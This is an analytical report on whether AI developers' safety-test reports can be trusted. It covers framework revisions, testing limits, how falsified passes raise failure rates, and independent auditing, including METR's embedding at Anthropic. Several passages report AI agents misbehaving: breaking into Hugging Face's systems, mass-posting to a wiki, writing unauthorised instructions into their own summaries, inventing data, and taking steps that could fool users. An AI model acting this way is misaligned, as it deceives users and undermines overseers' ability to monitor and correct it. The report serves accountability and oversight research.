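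In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had tied that commitment to successive levels of capability. Version 3.0 replaced it with promises to publish safety roadmaps and to report on risks every three to six months. According to a secondhand account, AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given the competition. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in over two years, and wanted to keep what worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

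In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards at Anthropic and with the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed of their own. But he adds that "the requirements got changed somewhat when inconvenient", and thinks Anthropic has basically given up on firm barriers to release.

Kaplan's reason deserves consideration because, if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the world may be no safer and that developer loses its influence over the others. But the same reason would justify dropping almost any safety rule that costs money. It also concerns the state of the industry, whereas a hospital or a bank wants to know about the model it is buying, which does not become safer when another developer releases a worse one.

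A company that never changed its rules while its models improved so quickly would be negligent, so revisions are not suspicious in themselves. Their timing is more informative. A developer may simply have learned something if it loosens a threshold a year before any model comes near it, but if it does so after seeing a model's results, it has changed the threshold to let its own model pass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four past versions from September 2023 to May 2025, then five from 24 February to 8 July 2026. Some of these may be trivial corrections, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the dates. A reader can compare the revision dates with the date of a model's tests and ask whether the model would also have passed under the previous version. If the developer won't answer, it is reasonable to assume that the model would have failed.

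### Was there time to test?

*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, published by The Decoder, mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. Outside testers have similarly complained that they get days with a model, when they used to get weeks. The rule of three gives a rough idea of what they lose. Suppose an outside team can run 50 long tasks a day. In four working days it can run 200, and if none fails, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. In 20 working days it could run 1,000 and, again with no failures, lower that limit to 0.3%.

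The number of days a review took is a poor measure of its quality by itself, because computers can now do in an afternoon some testing that used to take a team two weeks. OpenAI's revised framework relies partly on automated tests, alongside in-depth reviews. Some work is still slow, such as studying a model's failures and finding new ways to draw out abilities it did not show at first. If testers run out of time for this work, the model may look safer than it is.

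Testers can run short of money as well as time. Larger tests of a model's hacking skills use more and more computing power, and realistic material is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the cost of running it. A developer can easily afford this, but a nonprofit probably can't.

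Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release is too late, because a badly behaved model can do harm during training or the company's own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. A reader should therefore compare the test dates with both the release date and the day the developer's own staff began using the model. The card should also give the number of runs and the computing budget. It would help to know what the outside testers asked for and did not get, although their contracts may stop them from saying.

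### Immature science or dishonesty

A developer could reply, with a lot of evidence, that its reports are weak because nobody yet knows how to test these systems properly. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that "there is a crisis in benchmarking", since many models now score so well on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores are not very informative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's two years of experience with its policy produced no consensus on how risky particular models were, especially in biology. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) compares benchmark results to the behaviour of laboratory mice, which often differs from that of wild mice. Even Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the Arena's problems may have built up gradually, through a series of design choices.

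Hiscott nevertheless worries more about the companies' incentives, and points to the tobacco industry, which spent decades exploiting scientific uncertainty about smoking. The comparison shows that AI companies have a motive to do the same, but it is not evidence that they have done it. Hiscott concedes that some AI leaders themselves draw attention to the risks, though she suspects this may also serve their interests.

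The two explanations are compatible, and a vague test is easier to manipulate than a precise one. But while immature science can explain why a developer has no good measure of whether its model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, it can't explain why the developer leaves out which version it tested, how many times it ran the test and on what dates. The company already has these facts and could publish them at no cost. Omitting them should therefore count against a developer more than using crude methods does.

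Honest choices about testing should sometimes raise the apparent risk and sometimes lower it. If every doubtful choice in a report lowers it, incentives have probably influenced those choices, even if nobody lied. Differences in how a company reports good and bad news are also revealing. A company that repeats its coding benchmarks many times and prints margins of error evidently knows how to do the same for a safety test that it runs once and reports as a single figure.

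Internal messages are the best evidence because they can show what staff believed when they published the report. The Grenfell inquiry had Arconic's records, so it could show that the company knew its bad fire test was not an anomaly. A regulator with legal powers could get similar records from an AI developer. A buyer usually can't, but can point out an error and see how the developer responds. An honest team will normally rerun the test and publish the new figure even if it is worse.

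The distinction matters to a regulator considering a penalty and to anyone deciding how far to believe the same company next time. For someone deciding whether to use a model, it matters less than it seems, because a report that is too weak to support the claim is too weak whatever the reason.

### Invented results and voluntary disclosures

None of the cases above shows a developer making up a safety test result for one of the most advanced models. The votes for Llama 4 were real, and LeCun used "fudged" to describe the use of different models for different tests of ability. Pieces does not develop such advanced models and disputes the allegation against it. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks openly.

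This offers little reassurance. Elaine Thomas falsified steel tests for 32 years before a colleague noticed the altered cards, and the Navy had more right to inspect her foundry than most outsiders have to inspect an AI company's logs. A buyer should guard against the possibility that a developer has invented its results, but has no grounds to allege that it has.

Developers have also published things that make them look bad, which is some evidence on the other side. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model added unauthorised instructions to its own working summaries, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling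 at maximum speed for much longer". A company that cared only about its sales would probably not volunteer that.

According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI also set rules for future disclosures. Any employee can flag a case, and one who thinks colleagues have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which will generally be those that involve other organisations, take longer, even though outsiders most need to hear about them.

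Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid developer is three times as likely as a secretive one to publish such a list of incidents. After seeing the list, she should put the chance that the developer is candid at 75%. But a secretive developer might also publish minor incidents to win trust, particularly if outsiders have just embarrassed it, which lowers that figure.

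OpenAI had just been embarrassed. Eleven days earlier, it admitted that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers had described some 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki the day before the admission. In July, Hugging Face had announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer and only later found out that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That looks more like ignorance than concealment, but even an honest developer can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed.

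METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted clearly against their users' intentions. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post three, so more than half came from what developers had published about their own models. METR found 18 during its own tests, and companies shared the last two anonymously. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models behave worst, because a developer with no cases on the list may have well-behaved models, may not look for incidents, or may not publish what it finds. METR also warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported.

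These disclosures are evidence of candour, and they make it somewhat less likely that the same companies fabricate results outright. They are weaker evidence about any particular test result. Admitting that an unreleased model misbehaved is embarrassing but does not stop a launch, whereas reporting that a finished model failed a test might.

### When an AI makes up the data

Falsification, in the sense used so far, involves a person who knows that the result is false, but an AI agent could now falsify a test without any person knowing. Developers can have agents run tests, score the answers and write the report, and agents sometimes make up data. Among the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September, one model invented company earnings figures when it could not find the real ones, and another, during training, wrote itself instructions to fill in missing data without saying so. Neither was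 working on a safety test, but an agent that did the same while writing up a safety test would produce a false report, and the manager who signed it might believe it.

Asking the manager whether she falsified anything would then be useless. The reader should ask whether a person or a model did each part of the work, and whether a person compared a random sample of the report's figures with the raw logs. For now, checking against the logs should work quite well. METR judged that in five of its 44 cases the agent had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but in none had it effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

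## Estimating how much false passes raise failure rates

A buyer who suspects that some developers falsify their tests needs a rough idea of how much damage this does. A few false passes may hardly matter if nearly every system is safe anyway, but in other markets they could multiply the number of dangerous products. Fairly simple arithmetic gives an estimate, which studies of airbags, buildings and car inspections can partly check.

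### The share of passed systems that are unsafe

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI systems, 200 are unsafe. An honestly run test catches 90% of the unsafe systems and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. It therefore passes 20 unsafe systems and 760 safe ones, so 2.6% of the systems that pass are unsafe. The inputs here and in the calculations below are illustrative.

Now suppose that developers turn 30% of failing results into passes. Of the 180 unsafe systems that the test caught, 54 go on sale, along with 12 of the 40 safe systems that it failed by mistake. Buyers can then choose from 846 systems, of which 74 (8.7%) are unsafe.

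To repeat the calculation with other numbers, let *q* be the share of systems that are unsafe before testing, *s* the chance that the test catches an unsafe system, *a* the chance that it fails a safe one, and *f* the share of failing results that someone turns into passes. An unsafe system gets a pass if the test misses it, which has probability 1 − *s*, or if the test catches it and someone changes the result, which has probability *sf*. A safe system passes with probability 1 − *a* + *af*. The unsafe share of the passed systems is therefore

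*q*(1 − *s* + *sf*) / [*q*(1 − *s* + *sf*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a* + *af*)]

Suppose the industry improves the test so that it catches 99% of unsafe systems. If everyone is honest, only 0.26% of passed systems are unsafe. If developers still change 30% of failing results to passes, the figure is 7.4%, not much better than with the old test. Falsification multiplies the number of unsafe systems that pass by 1 + *fs*/(1 − *s*), which is 3.7 for the old test and about 31 for the new one. The factor is larger for a better test because such a test misses very few unsafe systems and catches many that a dishonest developer can release. With the new test, changing even 1% of failing results roughly doubles the unsafe share. If a test catches only 10% of unsafe systems, changing 30% of the failures lets through just 3% more of them.

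People who change a failing result may believe it was a false alarm, and they can be right most of the time and still do harm. If only 20 of the 1,000 systems are unsafe, the original test fails 18 of them and 49 safe ones, so nearly three in four failures are false alarms. Changing 30% of the failures to passes still makes the unsafe share of passing systems 3.6 times as large, because the person changing them can't tell which failures are real.

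The formula assumes that every failure is equally likely to become a pass. If people mostly turn narrow failures into passes, and these are less dangerous, the formula overstates the harm. But a developer with a very unsafe system may have the strongest motive to falsify its results. The Soviet managers in Harrison's files concealed large shortfalls, averaging more than 20% of the plan.

### From unsafe systems to failures in use

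The field failure rate depends on how often each kind of system fails as well as on the unsafe share, because an unsafe system works properly most of the time and a safe one occasionally fails. Suppose an unsafe dose assistant gives four dangerous answers per 1,000 questions and a safe one gives 0.1. If hospitals use all the assistants that passed equally, the field failure rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the shares of unsafe and safe assistants among those that passed.

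| Unsafe before testing | Unsafe systems the test catches | Failures turned into passes | Unsafe among passed systems | Dangerous answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | none | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 90% | 30% | 8.7% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 99% | none | 0.26% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 99% | 30% | 7.4% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.65 |

With the 90% test, falsification makes the unsafe share 3.4 times as large but only slightly more than doubles the rate of dangerous answers. The rate rises less because safe assistants also make mistakes, and there are so many safe assistants that they produce about half of all dangerous answers under honest testing. With the 99% test, the unsafe share becomes 28 times as large and the rate of dangerous answers 3.5 times as large. Anyone who quotes a multiplier should therefore specify whether it refers to the unsafe share or the rate of dangerous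 answers.

### Less care and fewer repairs

Developers who expect to pass whatever happens have less reason to spend money on safety, so *q* may rise. The last row of the table assumes it rises from 20% to 30%. The unsafe share is then 14%, and dangerous answers are more than three times as common as under honest testing. If developers stayed as careful as before, falsification could at worst make the test useless and leave buyers with the original 20%, but if they become less careful, the share could go above 20%. The effect is probably real, since factories in Gujarat cut their pollution after their auditors began to report more honestly, but its size for AI is a guess.

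Falsification also hides failures that developers could have repaired. The formula assumes that a system that fails testing is never released, but a developer will usually fix it and try again. If the repairs always worked and all 1,000 systems went on sale, buyers would get 20 unsafe ones under honest testing and 74 under falsification. An unrepaired fault can also last beyond one release, because the developer may build its next version on top of it.

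### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese company, was the second-largest supplier of airbag systems in the world. An airbag contains an inflator, which burns a chemical to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. From 2000 Takata used ammonium nitrate, which allowed smaller and lighter inflators but is unstable unless the manufacturer treats it. Some of the inflators exploded in crashes and fired metal fragments at drivers and passengers.

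In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Takata admitted giving car makers false test data on its airbag inflators from about 2000 to 2015. Three executives called removing or altering bad results "XX-ing" the data. In June 2005 one of them wrote that they had no choice and needed to "cross the bridge together". Most of the false data concerned the pressure and gases that the inflators produced. Takata accepted that car makers who knew the true results would have demanded repairs or refused the inflators. Senior executives knew about some of the falsification by 2009, but the company disciplined nobody until 2015. It agreed to pay $1 billion: a $25 million fine, $850 million for car makers and $125 million for injured people.

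NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, has confirmed 28 deaths from exploding Takata inflators in the United States and counts at least 400 alleged injuries. About 67 million airbags are under recall in the country. Claims Journal (2024) puts the worldwide recall at more than 100 million vehicles.

The fault that Takata hid in 2000 may not be the one that caused these deaths, so they can't simply be attributed to the false reports. Lawyers for Takata's American subsidiary reconstructed the events in a report to the regulator (TK Holdings, 2016). In February 2000, four months before production was due to start, a car maker asked for a different shape of propellant. Three inflators burst during tests in late May, and Takata left them out of its report to the car maker on 23 June. Two engineers wrote down the discrepancies that autumn, apparently without effect. Takata's engineers suspected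 that grinding one ingredient too finely had weakened the propellant, so the company stopped grinding it so finely in October. The inflators then passed a full set of new tests, which Takata did not mention to the car maker. Inflators made since June were already going into cars.

The lawyers concluded that the ground ingredient did not cause the explosions on the road. They said that years of heat and humidity had damaged the propellant, and that the tests car makers required could not predict this. The lawyers were defending Takata, but an outside statistician also found no difference in explosion rates between inflators with and without the ground ingredient, and NHTSA also attributes the explosions to heat and humidity. Honda (2016), which had strong reason to blame Takata, ordered an audit of inflators in its American cars that were not yet under recall. The auditors found more manipulated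 data, but no hidden explosions in the tests they reviewed.

If the lawyers are right, *s* was close to zero for the fault that mattered, so changing the results of those tests let through few extra inflators with that fault. Even tests of old inflators could easily miss it. Blomquist, an expert whose report NHTSA published, points out that many types of defective inflator burst less than 1% of the time. At a rate of 1%, a test of 30 inflators has only a 26% chance of producing an explosion. The rate ranged from 0.07% to 2.2% across designs in Takata's tests, according to Gardner Web, but Auto Dealer Today reports an NHTSA alert that some inflators in Hondas and Acuras from 2001 to 2003 had up to a 50% chance of bursting in a crash.

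Falsification could still have caused deaths in other ways. If car makers had known in 2000 that inflators were bursting, they might have rejected ammonium nitrate, and the humidity problem would never have arisen in customers' cars. The executives also kept withholding test data after inflators began to explode in those cars, which may have delayed the recalls. Minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Takata had heard about three serious incidents in the first half of 2007, but the first recall came in November 2008. They also found emails suggesting that the company had halted safety audits to save money. So the false reports probably contributed to some of the 28 deaths, but nobody can say how many.

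### Corruption and earthquake deaths

Magnitude 7 earthquakes struck Haiti and New Zealand in 2010, killing at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti and nobody in New Zealand. In *Corruption kills*, Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) blame poor building practices for much of this difference. Builders can leave out expensive parts of a structure and cover the gaps, and inspectors can take bribes to approve the result.

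Poor countries tend to be more corrupt, but they also have weak buildings for other reasons, such as cheap materials and little training. To separate the effects of corruption from those of poverty, Ambraseys and Bilham plotted each country's income per head against its score on an index of perceived corruption, and fitted a line to show the corruption expected at each income level. They calculated that about 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 were in countries more corrupt than their income predicts.

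This removes only part of the effect of poverty, because a country like Haiti is both very poor and unusually corrupt for its income. Ambraseys and Bilham acknowledge that they cannot fully separate poverty from corruption, and that their figures have "no predictive value". The index records what business people and other observers think about corruption in general, not how often inspectors approve bad buildings. What matters is how corrupt a country was when its houses were built, but the index began only in 1995, so the researchers had to assume that earlier corruption was similar. A few huge disasters dominate the death total, and estimates for Haiti alone range from under 85,000 to 300,000.

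We also can't convert the 83% into a multiplier without knowing what share of the people at risk live in the unusually corrupt countries. If 83% of them do, their risk is no higher than anyone else's, and if 60% do, it is about three times as high. The article counts deaths without dividing them by the number of people exposed. Comparing individual earthquakes is also unreliable, since the death toll depends heavily on the hour and the distance from a city. About six weeks after the article appeared, a smaller earthquake killed 185 people in Christchurch, New Zealand. It still seems very likely that corrupt inspection kills people in earthquakes, but we can't estimate how many from this study.

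### Dishonest smog checks

Many governments require smog checks, which test cars' exhaust. These checks provide better evidence than disasters do, because researchers can use the records of millions of ordinary inspections rather than only the frauds that somebody noticed.

Oliva (2012), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, studied Mexico City's emissions-test records for 2003, which cover 1.6 million vehicles and 80 test centres. A computer recorded the exhaust readings, so technicians could not alter them. But technicians typed in each car's details, so a bribed technician could test a clean "donor" car and enter a dirty car's details instead. Because two readings from the same car resemble each other more than readings from different cars, Oliva looked for centres where consecutive readings were unusually similar, and found signs of cheating at 63 of the 80. She then compared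 pass rates across the city with those at the cleanest centres, and estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of older cars had paid a bribe, typically of about $20.

These figures give a rough idea of *f*. In Oliva's model, the cars had an average chance of about 75% of passing an honest test. If every owner who bribed a technician would otherwise have failed, the bribes turned 9.6 out of every 25 failures into passes, or 38%. If those owners were no more likely to fail than anyone else, the figure is about 10%. The 30% used in the calculations above is not absurdly high, at least for a corrupt market. Oliva inferred the bribes from statistics rather than observing them. Her 9.6% estimate may also be too low, because owners of dirty cars may prefer corrupt centres, which would make the cars at honest centres unusually clean. An alternative method that reduces this problem gave 14%.

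Honest smog checks also give wrong results. Oliva cites research in Phoenix, Arizona, which found that 8% of cars that passed on the first attempt would fail an immediate retest, as would 32% of cars that passed only on the second attempt. Owners can therefore sometimes get a false pass legally, without a bribe, by repeating the test until the car passes.

Preventing the cheating might not have been worth the cost. Oliva estimated that ending it and making retests more expensive would have avoided 1,443 tons of pollution. The reduction in deaths would have been worth about $1.5 million, but car owners would have paid $3.7 million.

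Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, measured what happens when inspectors become more lenient. In Chile, private companies run the car inspection stations, and the government decides how many companies may operate in each area. It let an additional competitor into 13 local markets. The researchers compared these markets with 49 others, using over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old and following the same cars at the same stations.

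When a competitor arrived, the share of cars passing the smog check at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, halving the share that failed. If the stations had been honest until then, *f* was about 0.5. Nobody saw them cheat, but a new competitor would not by itself make cars' exhaust cleaner. Inspections also became 26% shorter, which could mean either better service or less careful work. However, the estimated rise in pass rates is smaller and less certain without adjusting for each station's own long-term trend.

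The Chilean data also show that failed tests lead to repairs, which false passes prevent. In areas with only one company, a car that failed one year was ten percentage points more likely to pass the next year.

Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in the areas with a new competitor. This estimate is based on only seven areas and has wide margins of error, and the rise fades after two years. The estimate also looks too high. Barahona and colleagues separately calculated that lenient stations raise car emissions by 31% in Santiago, where competition is strongest, and by 19% elsewhere. A 31% rise in car emissions would raise total particle pollution by 20% only if cars produced nearly two thirds of it, and stoves and factories also produce a lot. The calculated rise in car emissions seems more believable, though it assumes that a company without competitors inspects honestly. On the same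 assumption, abolishing the checks would raise emissions in Santiago by 55%, so lenient stations there cancel more than half the benefit of testing.

The multiplier in Chile is thus about 1.2 to 1.3, well below the 2.2 for dangerous answers in the first example. This is mainly because cars in good condition also pollute, and there are far more of them. False passes have a bigger effect on harms that safe systems rarely cause.

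Stations also became more lenient about brakes and other safety checks, but the researchers found no effect on accidents. Drivers may notice bad brakes and repair them anyway, or mechanical faults may cause too few accidents for an effect to be detectable. Exhaust is different because drivers don't notice it and other people breathe it. By the same reasoning, a false pass should do less harm when an AI system's mistakes are obvious to its user, such as code that doesn't run, than when they look like correct answers.

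### Why famous frauds are a poor guide

Most people hear about a falsified test only after a disaster. Sapa's fraud may have caused NASA to lose two satellites, while Bradken's caused no known accident. Suppose ten of 100 frauds cause disasters, and investigators uncover nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Half of the known frauds will then have ended in disaster, compared with a tenth of all frauds.

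Some harmful frauds also stay hidden because nobody connects the harm with a test. A person with lung disease in Santiago will never know which car should have failed its inspection. Well-known cases probably exaggerate the harm from a typical fraud, but they also leave out harm that nobody traces to a test. The smog-check studies avoid much of this problem and deserve more weight than the other evidence here, although car exhausts have little in common with language models.

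### What could change the multiplier for AI

No one appears to have measured the multiplier for AI. Researchers would need to compare the failure rates, in use, of similar models whose tests were falsified and models whose tests were honest. No leading developer is known to have invented a safety result, so researchers have no models for the falsified group. Several differences between AI and physical products still suggest how the multiplier might differ for AI.

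Engineers usually build in spare strength. Takata's reports, for example, mention a safety factor, which is the strength of the inflator divided by the highest pressure inside it. If a metal part is twice as strong as it needs to be, a batch that falls 10% short of the standard will still hold. AI systems often have no such margin, especially against people looking for weak points. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each new wording is an independent attempt, an attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If the developer falsified that figure and the model really refuses 90%, the attacker needs only about seven. Buyers can add a margin, for instance by having a pharmacist check every dose an AI assistant recommends, but they may drop the check because the assistant passed its test.

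A false pass for a batch of steel affects only the customers who bought that batch, whereas a flaw in an AI model reaches every user. Suppose that 8.7% of passed assistants are unsafe. If ten hospitals buy ten unrelated assistants, there is a 60% chance that at least one hospital has an unsafe one, but practically no chance that all ten do. If they all buy the same assistant, there is an 8.7% chance that all ten have an unsafe one. The average number of hospitals affected is the same, but the worst case is far more likely, and no hospital can switch to a neighbour's system when its own fails. A second AI that checks the first may not help if both use the same underlying model. Takata's airbags are an earlier example of a shared flaw, and 19 car makers had to recall them.

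Developers also change their models after testing, and customers connect them to new tools, so an old test is less likely to have caught the current system's faults. If *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first example, 11.6% of passed systems are unsafe even when everyone is honest, and 14.4% are unsafe when developers change 30% of failing results to passes. The multiplier drops to 1.2 only because the honest test now misses half of the unsafe systems, so a low multiplier does not show that a market is safe.

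The difference most in AI's favour is the speed of correction. Owners have to take cars with Takata airbags to a dealer for repair. By January 2021, about 50 million of the 67 million inflators had been replaced or otherwise accounted for, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Dealership Guy reports that more than 4.8 million vehicles were still unrepaired twelve years after the 2014 recall. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw or replace it for everybody within hours. It can't do this with a model that people have downloaded, such as Llama 4, or undo what users have already done with a dangerous answer.

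A quick repair also helps only after somebody notices the problem. Suppose hospitals ask the unsafe dose assistant 100,000 questions a day and it gives 400 dangerous answers a day. If the developer notices after 90 days and takes one day to fix it, the assistant will have given 36,400 dangerous answers, 36,000 of them before the developer noticed. A false pass is likely to lengthen this delay, because staff who think the assistant is safe have less reason to check its answers.

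## Choosing who tests, who pays and who may publish

A tester is more likely to report a failure if she loses nothing by doing so. Hiring a third-party auditor is not enough to ensure this, because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays can depend on it as much as an employee does. The best evidence on how to remove that dependence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in India.

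### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

The court that designed the system saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. These rules achieved little. Auditors and people at the plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). That was less than it usually cost to take the readings and analyse them in a laboratory, so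 some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to act on, and its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something different for two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors, and chose half of the plants in each region at random for a new system. It made four changes:

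- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings. In these back-checks, the agency arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
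- From the start of the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how accurate the readings were, judged by the back-checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the agencies to a random sample of plants under the old system. They found 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new system the figure was about 6%, a drop of 23 percentage points, or 80%.

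Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one. The reform therefore did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. This is encouraging for people who design testing systems, because changing how testers are paid is much easier than finding out which ones are honest.

Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. If pollution followed a bell curve, this drop would make a mid-range plant cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator, which can fine or close a plant, kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

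Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A government that copied only random assignment, because it is cheap, would be guessing that it works without the other changes.

Assignment might still matter, because a developer that chooses its own auditor can replace one that reports honestly. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 on each audit of an AI developer and expects four more audits from the same client. If an honest but harsh report would make the client go elsewhere, the auditor would lose $200,000 by writing it. If a lottery assigned the audits instead, the report would not affect the auditor's chance of getting the next one.

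Two features of the Gujarat audits may not carry over to AI. The auditors measured known pollutants against fixed legal limits, whereas two competent teams can disagree about whether an AI's answer is dangerous. The honest reports also went to a regulator that could punish the plant, and they might have had much less effect if only the plant's management had read them.

### What a 20% back-check catches

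If an agency back-checks 20% of readings, picked independently at random, an auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping. The chance that the agency picks none of her invented readings falls to about 11% (0.8^10) if she invents ten, and about 1% if she invents 20. So a regulator can catch most auditors who habitually invent readings for roughly a fifth of the cost of repeating every measurement. The auditors in Gujarat knew the odds of a back-check but not the dates, so they could not behave well only when one was due.

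This calculation assumes that a back-check always exposes a false reading. But pollution changes from day to day, so an honest reading may differ from one taken two weeks later. If a back-check exposes a false reading only half the time, the chance that ten false readings all go undetected is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A regulator can deal with this by averaging the error over many readings, as with retests of metal.

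Back-checks are worse at protecting a single important result. If an AI developer runs 20 safety tests on a model and falsifies one, an outsider who repeats four at random will miss it 80% of the time. The outsider should always repeat the tests on which the release depends and sample from the rest. It should also choose the sample after the developer has handed in all its results. Otherwise the developer can be careful with only the tests that it knows will be repeated.

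### Inspectors inside Soviet weapons factories

An inspector who works in a factory can see how the product is made, which a visitor who only repeats a measurement cannot. The Soviet armed forces kept such inspectors, called military representatives, in the factories that made their weapons. The main English-language accounts are a study of military acceptance by Mark Harrison and Nikolai Simonov (2000) and *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* by Andrei Markevich and Harrison (2006).

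The representatives worked for the buyer, the army, and not for the factory. They checked the weapons against the specification and could refuse any that fell short. They also examined the factory's costs, because the army suspected it of overcharging. A director could not claim to have met his plan until the army accepted his output, so a refusal hurt him. Few civilian customers had similar power, and no outside evaluator at an AI company has it today.

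In practice the power was hard to use. The army needed the weapons and often had no other supplier, so an officer who refused a batch left the army short. The director could complain to his ministry or to local party officials, who also wanted the plan fulfilled. The officer spent his working life among the factory's staff, and might depend on the factory for everyday comforts. It could be easier for everyone if he signed for slightly faulty goods and the factory promised to fix them. Soviet weapons were generally better made than Soviet consumer goods. The inspectors probably deserve some of the credit, but defence factories also had first call on good materials and skilled workers.

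The same pressures could affect an evaluator who works in an AI company's office for a year. She will make friends there and may hope for a job. If her employer rotates its evaluators, it loses some of their knowledge of the company but weakens these ties.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said that Anthropic would do so at once. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as Anthropic summarises it, is loose enough that a company could keep it with either a brief visit or a permanent team.

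On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their job covers Anthropic's practices as well as its finished models. Amodei's pledge has no end date. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

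Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help criminals, and some would help competitors, such as details of training. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although AI companies also give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

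Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR may disclose that Anthropic has removed information and whether a finding depended on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report, shows how much this power matters. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason and may well be the true one. But METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader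 has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR has better terms than it used to. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. But in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the published account of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation (METR, 2026).

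Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

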